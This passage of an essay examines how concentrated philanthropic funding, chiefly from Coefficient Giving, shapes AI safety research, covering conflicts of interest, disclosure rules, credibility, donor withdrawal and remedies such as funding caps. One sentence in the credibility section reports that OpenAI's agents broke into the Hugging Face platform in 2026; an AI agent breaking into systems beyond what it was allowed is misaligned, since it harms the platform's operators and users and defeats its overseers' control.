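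Its staff have replied that other donors were willing to fund conservative policy groups and that good proposals were scarcer than money. That may be true, but excluding a group can cause a shortage of proposals. Someone who hears that the largest donor won't support conservative think tanks may never start one, just as a historian in the 1990s might never have proposed a Templeton project criticizing the view that science and religion are in harmony.

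So this effect probably recurs among independent nonprofits. It is much less likely to determine what AI companies study, because they don't need Coefficient Giving's money.

### Insiders and the rules on disclosure

Holden Karnofsky has ties to the largest funder and to two leading AI companies. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and led it as chief executive and later co-chief executive, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. He also served on the board of OpenAI, which received $30 million from Open Philanthropy. His wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI before she co-founded Anthropic, where she is president.

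Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 but planned to stay on its board. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and wanted to remove any confusion about his role, especially given his marriage. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safety measures to its models' abilities.

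When Karnofsky announced the Carnegie job, someone raised the conflict of interest. He answered that the job gave him no authority over grants. He added that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the shares he was exposed to. This is a reasonable answer about the Carnegie job, but it doesn't cover the years when he oversaw grants. A person can also sincerely support rules that cost a company money and still prefer the milder of two rules.

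The OpenAI grant shows how hard it is to tell what effect such ties have. Campos and Schiff report that critics think the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, slightly earlier, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. Both sides are guessing about what would have happened without the grant.

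Other ties are smaller. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, once sat on Anthropic's board and resigned because the role conflicted with that work. Berger discloses in a note to his letter that his wife became a research manager at MATS in December 2025. MATS trains AI safety researchers, and Coefficient Giving has funded it since 2019, when it was a student side project.

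Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to keep a list of relevant relationships, including relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and to update it at least once a year. The organisation's lawyers can recommend disclosing a conflict to the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the grantmaker from the grant. The organisation also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards.

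These are sensible rules, but outsiders can't see how staff apply them. Open Philanthropy used to publish such relationships alongside its grants. It generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, because it thought some intruded on people's privacy (Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*). In 2026 Coefficient Giving also simplified approvals, so that a typical grant needs only one active sign-off besides the main investigator's. Faster decisions help grantees, but with fewer sign-offs, fewer people can notice a conflict that someone forgot to list.

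More openness is possible. *Relationship Disclosures*, for example, says that Daniela Amodei sits on GiveWell's board and stays out of its decisions about two Anthropic trustees and the organisations they lead. Readers can disagree about whether that is enough, but they know which relationships to ask about.

Overlap between funders, grantees and companies clearly recurs in AI safety, but whether it has biased grants is unknown. The possible bias is more serious than at Templeton, where the trustees who won prizes had no shares in a company the field was supposed to scrutinise. Campos and Schiff repeat a comparison to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. They think such ties may make funders less willing to support work that AI company leaders would find hostile.

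### Borrowed and damaged credibility

Several critics accuse effective altruists of using their money to promote one view of AI risk. One is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google after a dispute over her research on language models. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues have made a similar charge. These critics say the donors built a field around future catastrophes and drew attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Campos and Schiff, who are more sympathetic to the field, quote a description of it as a "near-monoculture". They write that Open Philanthropy's money let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels".

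The charge resembles A. C. Grayling's complaint about Templeton and borrowed respectability. The money certainly gave one set of concerns more researchers, conferences and policy staff. It's harder to argue that it created those concerns, because some of the best-known people who hold them didn't need the money.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, before they became prominent critics of AI development. Hinton left Google in 2023 because of his worries about AI, and Bengio signed that year's open letter calling for a pause. Neither depended on effective altruists for a career or a reputation. Their concern is good evidence that a well-informed scientist can come to fear AI without a grant, though it doesn't prove that the danger is real.

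Philanthropy could still have made their views more prominent. Nonprofits organised the pause letter and the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed that statement, and it got far more coverage than any one signatory would have got alone. Gebru and other researchers in AI ethics criticised the campaign for a pause, although Gebru had also wanted to slow AI down. Some also asked why Hinton had said nothing when Google pushed Gebru out. That is a fair question about Hinton's priorities, but the answer doesn't affect how dangerous AI is.

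The hostility between AI safety and AI ethics might have been partly avoidable. In *New Report on Early Field Growth*, a study of earlier attempts to build new fields, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) found that advocates of cryonics (freezing dead bodies in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology had made enemies of scientists in neighbouring fields. They did so by courting the public before doing much technical work and by disparaging the people who knew most about it. AI safety avoided this with many machine-learning researchers by producing experiments they could use. It did worse with AI ethics, which competed for some of the same public attention and funding.

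Coefficient Giving's support can also count against a grantee. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the effective-altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage". Smith notes that the link to effective altruism has made Coefficient Giving a target for people in industry who think safety fears are exaggerated. Coefficient Giving accepts that a policy group's influence depends partly on who funds it. For example, a conservative group is more persuasive when its donors are recognisably conservative, and a European group is more persuasive when its donors are European.

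Technical work seems to suffer less. Coefficient Giving helped pay for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests, and LAB-Bench, which tests biological knowledge. Developers and government institutes now use such tests to check models before release. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the incident, even though Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Nothing in AI safety so far matches the Royal Society's refusal of Templeton money.

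Donor funding is therefore likely to damage the credibility of policy work but unlikely, at least for now, to damage that of technical research. Critics charge that people believe in catastrophic risk because of donors' money. This is probably wrong about the leading scientists, but the money may partly explain how much attention the belief gets.

### When the funder leaves

Apart from FTX's collapse, a sudden exit has already happened. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew funding that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving and less than 10 per cent of its giving in any one focus area. It apologised to the grantees and said the decision didn't reflect the value of their work. Supporting so many causes had stretched its leaders too thin, and they wanted to concentrate on the ones they felt more committed to.

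A cut of less than 5 per cent can be very large for the organisations it falls on. A group that loses a donor who provided 80 per cent of its budget has to raise five times as much as before from everyone else to replace the money. A group that loses half its budget must double its other income, and one that loses 20 per cent must increase it by a quarter.

Good Ventures stressed that it, and not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. A grantee could therefore have convinced every specialist who knew its work and still lost its funding. Moskovitz later explained publicly that each unusual grant used up his time, energy and political influence as well as money, because he had to answer for it. He accepted a critic's report that his decisions had made people at Open Philanthropy more guarded, and said he hadn't intended that.

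By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider research on AI sentience again, along with a wider range of conservative policy work. This was good news for those subjects, but researchers who had taken other jobs in the meantime might not come back. More researchers are likely to leave, because the donors are free to change their minds and many grantees would struggle to find other funding. The closure of Templeton's philosophy department shows that a foundation with a fixed charter can also withdraw support from a subject.

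### Four differences from Templeton

The most important difference is that researchers can often check claims about AI systems. For example, an outside team can attack Redwood's safeguards and count how often they fail. If funding had favoured a method that doesn't work, critics could show this in weeks, without waiting for the kind of large trial that exposed the heart drugs.

This protection doesn't extend to the field's biggest questions. Campos and Schiff point out that nobody can learn from past extinctions, and that if no catastrophe happens, nobody will know which grant prevented it. Funders have to rely on indirect signs, which they choose according to what they already believe about the risk. Selective funding could therefore shift opinion on whether to pause AI development and whether to work with AI companies, where the funders' own outlook matters most, and no experiment would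 correct the shift.

The second difference is that governments and companies also pay for AI safety research. A researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving may find a job at Google DeepMind or a government institute, whereas a specialist in divine action had few such choices. But Berger says the government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and a company job doesn't help someone who wants to campaign against that company.

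Coefficient Giving also wants other donors to fund the field. In a 2025 appeal, it described the field's funding as concentrated in its own hands and invited other donors to correct its blind spots. It has also offered to match what some grantees raise elsewhere, dollar for dollar. Templeton's president expressed a similar wish for other donors, but Coefficient Giving has done more to attract them. Its team for advising other donors grew from two people to ten in 2025, and that year Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million of those donors' money, about a fifth of the total it directed across all causes.

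This reduces dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, but it does less to diversify the judgements behind grants, because twenty donors advised by the same office may fund what it recommends. Coefficient Giving says that other funders, such as Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, give independent advice. Their growth is probably a better sign of diversity than the number of donors.

Finally, Coefficient Giving has no charter like Templeton's to fix its beliefs. Berger writes that his organisation has no "single theory of change" for AI, and that he was at first sceptical of his colleagues' work on it. He changed his mind as AI advanced faster than he expected. An institution whose leader can do that is less likely to defend an error for thirty years. It can still have a shared outlook if it keeps hiring from the same circles.

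### Whether company money brings a different bias

John Templeton wanted research to reveal more about God, but he didn't stand to make money from the answer. Anthropic's founders and employees, who have pledged shares to charity, may have both beliefs about AI safety and a financial interest in what research on it finds. If governments stopped the development of more powerful models, those shares would probably lose much of their value.

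Muehlhauser, who studied the spread of neoliberal ideas, thought that decades of spending on academic work had helped them succeed, but he doubted that the method would work as well for ideas that didn't benefit rich backers. Some approaches to AI safety benefit AI companies. Research that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, whereas a campaign to halt its development could keep it off the market. Donors who own shares in these companies could sincerely prefer to fund the research, and their preference could shape the field without anyone telling grantees what to conclude.

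This is the same selection effect that Holman and Bruner described in the drug industry, though AI donors might avoid it. Thousands of employees won't all agree, and some of them may give to their employer's critics. Donors can also sell their shares before they choose grantees, which removes their direct financial interest, though they would still have their friends and professional loyalties. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". It gives away its own AI shares, which supports his claim, but it can't control the motives of the donors it may soon advise.

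The prospect of the money may already affect behaviour. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that charities will all pitch to Anthropic's staff directly, and that some may be less than honest to raise more. An organisation that hopes for a large gift in 2027 has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic in 2026. Nobody has shown that any organisation has done this, and hardly any of the money has arrived. The size of any bias is therefore unknown, but it would probably favour technical research and moderate policy over attempts to stop the industry.

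### Remedies and their costs

Capping one donor's share of a grantee's budget is the most direct protection against that donor's sudden exit. GiveWell (2017) limits support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures to 20 per cent of its operating expenses, though the cap doesn't cover the money GiveWell passes on to charities. Coefficient Giving says many of its top AI grantees also want any single source to provide only a minority of their funding.

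Grantees can't all follow GiveWell's example at once. Other AI safety funders expected to give about $852 million in 2026. If no organisation could take more than half its budget from Coefficient Giving, that would limit Coefficient Giving to $852 million, rather than the $1 billion it planned to give. A 20 per cent cap would limit it to $213 million and reduce the field's total funding by more than 40 per cent. Strict caps make sense for groups whose independence matters most, such as those that evaluate AI models or advise governments, but a cap might force a new research group with no other donor to close.

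If a panel of outside judges chooses the grants, one programme officer's blind spots matter less and a donor's friends have less of an advantage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons already work roughly this way. But a panel can't stop a donor from leaving, and, like the judges of the Templeton course awards, it can choose only among subjects the donor is willing to support.

Having several large funders could help with both exits and blind spots, provided they think differently from one another. The donor adviser who described the strategy meetings would rather have two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving than one twice as big. He concedes that new foundations would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, pay twice for some projects and make worse decisions at first. If they hired people with the same training and views, they would add little diversity.

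A more serious objection is that extra funders make it more likely that someone will back a harmful project, such as research that helps people misuse AI. If each funder can act alone, the project needs approval from only the most optimistic one. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. But extra funders also give a good project more chances. To use invented figures, suppose each funder independently has a 5 per cent chance of approving a particular harmful project and a 60 per cent chance of approving a particular good one. Adding a second funder raises the harmful project's chance of being funded to about 10 per cent and the good project's to 84 per cent.

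| | One funder | Five funders, any of whom can act alone | Five funders, three of whom must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the harmful project gets money | 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the good project gets money | 60% | 99% | 68% |

The adviser answers that there would be perhaps a dozen large funders rather than hundreds, and that they could consult each other before backing anything risky. He argues that a single dominant funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. The last column supports him, since five funders who require a majority do better than one on both measures. This advantage depends on the funders making different mistakes. If all five always reached the same decision, every column would show 5 and 60 per cent.

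The table also leaves out a drawback of majority rule. A project that looks strange to most funders would have much less than a 60 per cent chance of approval from each of them. AI safety looked strange to most funders ten years ago, and even Berger doubted it. Funders could keep the rule for grants that might cause serious harm and let each other act alone on the rest. They would then have to agree on which grants were dangerous, and in AI safety they often disagree about that.
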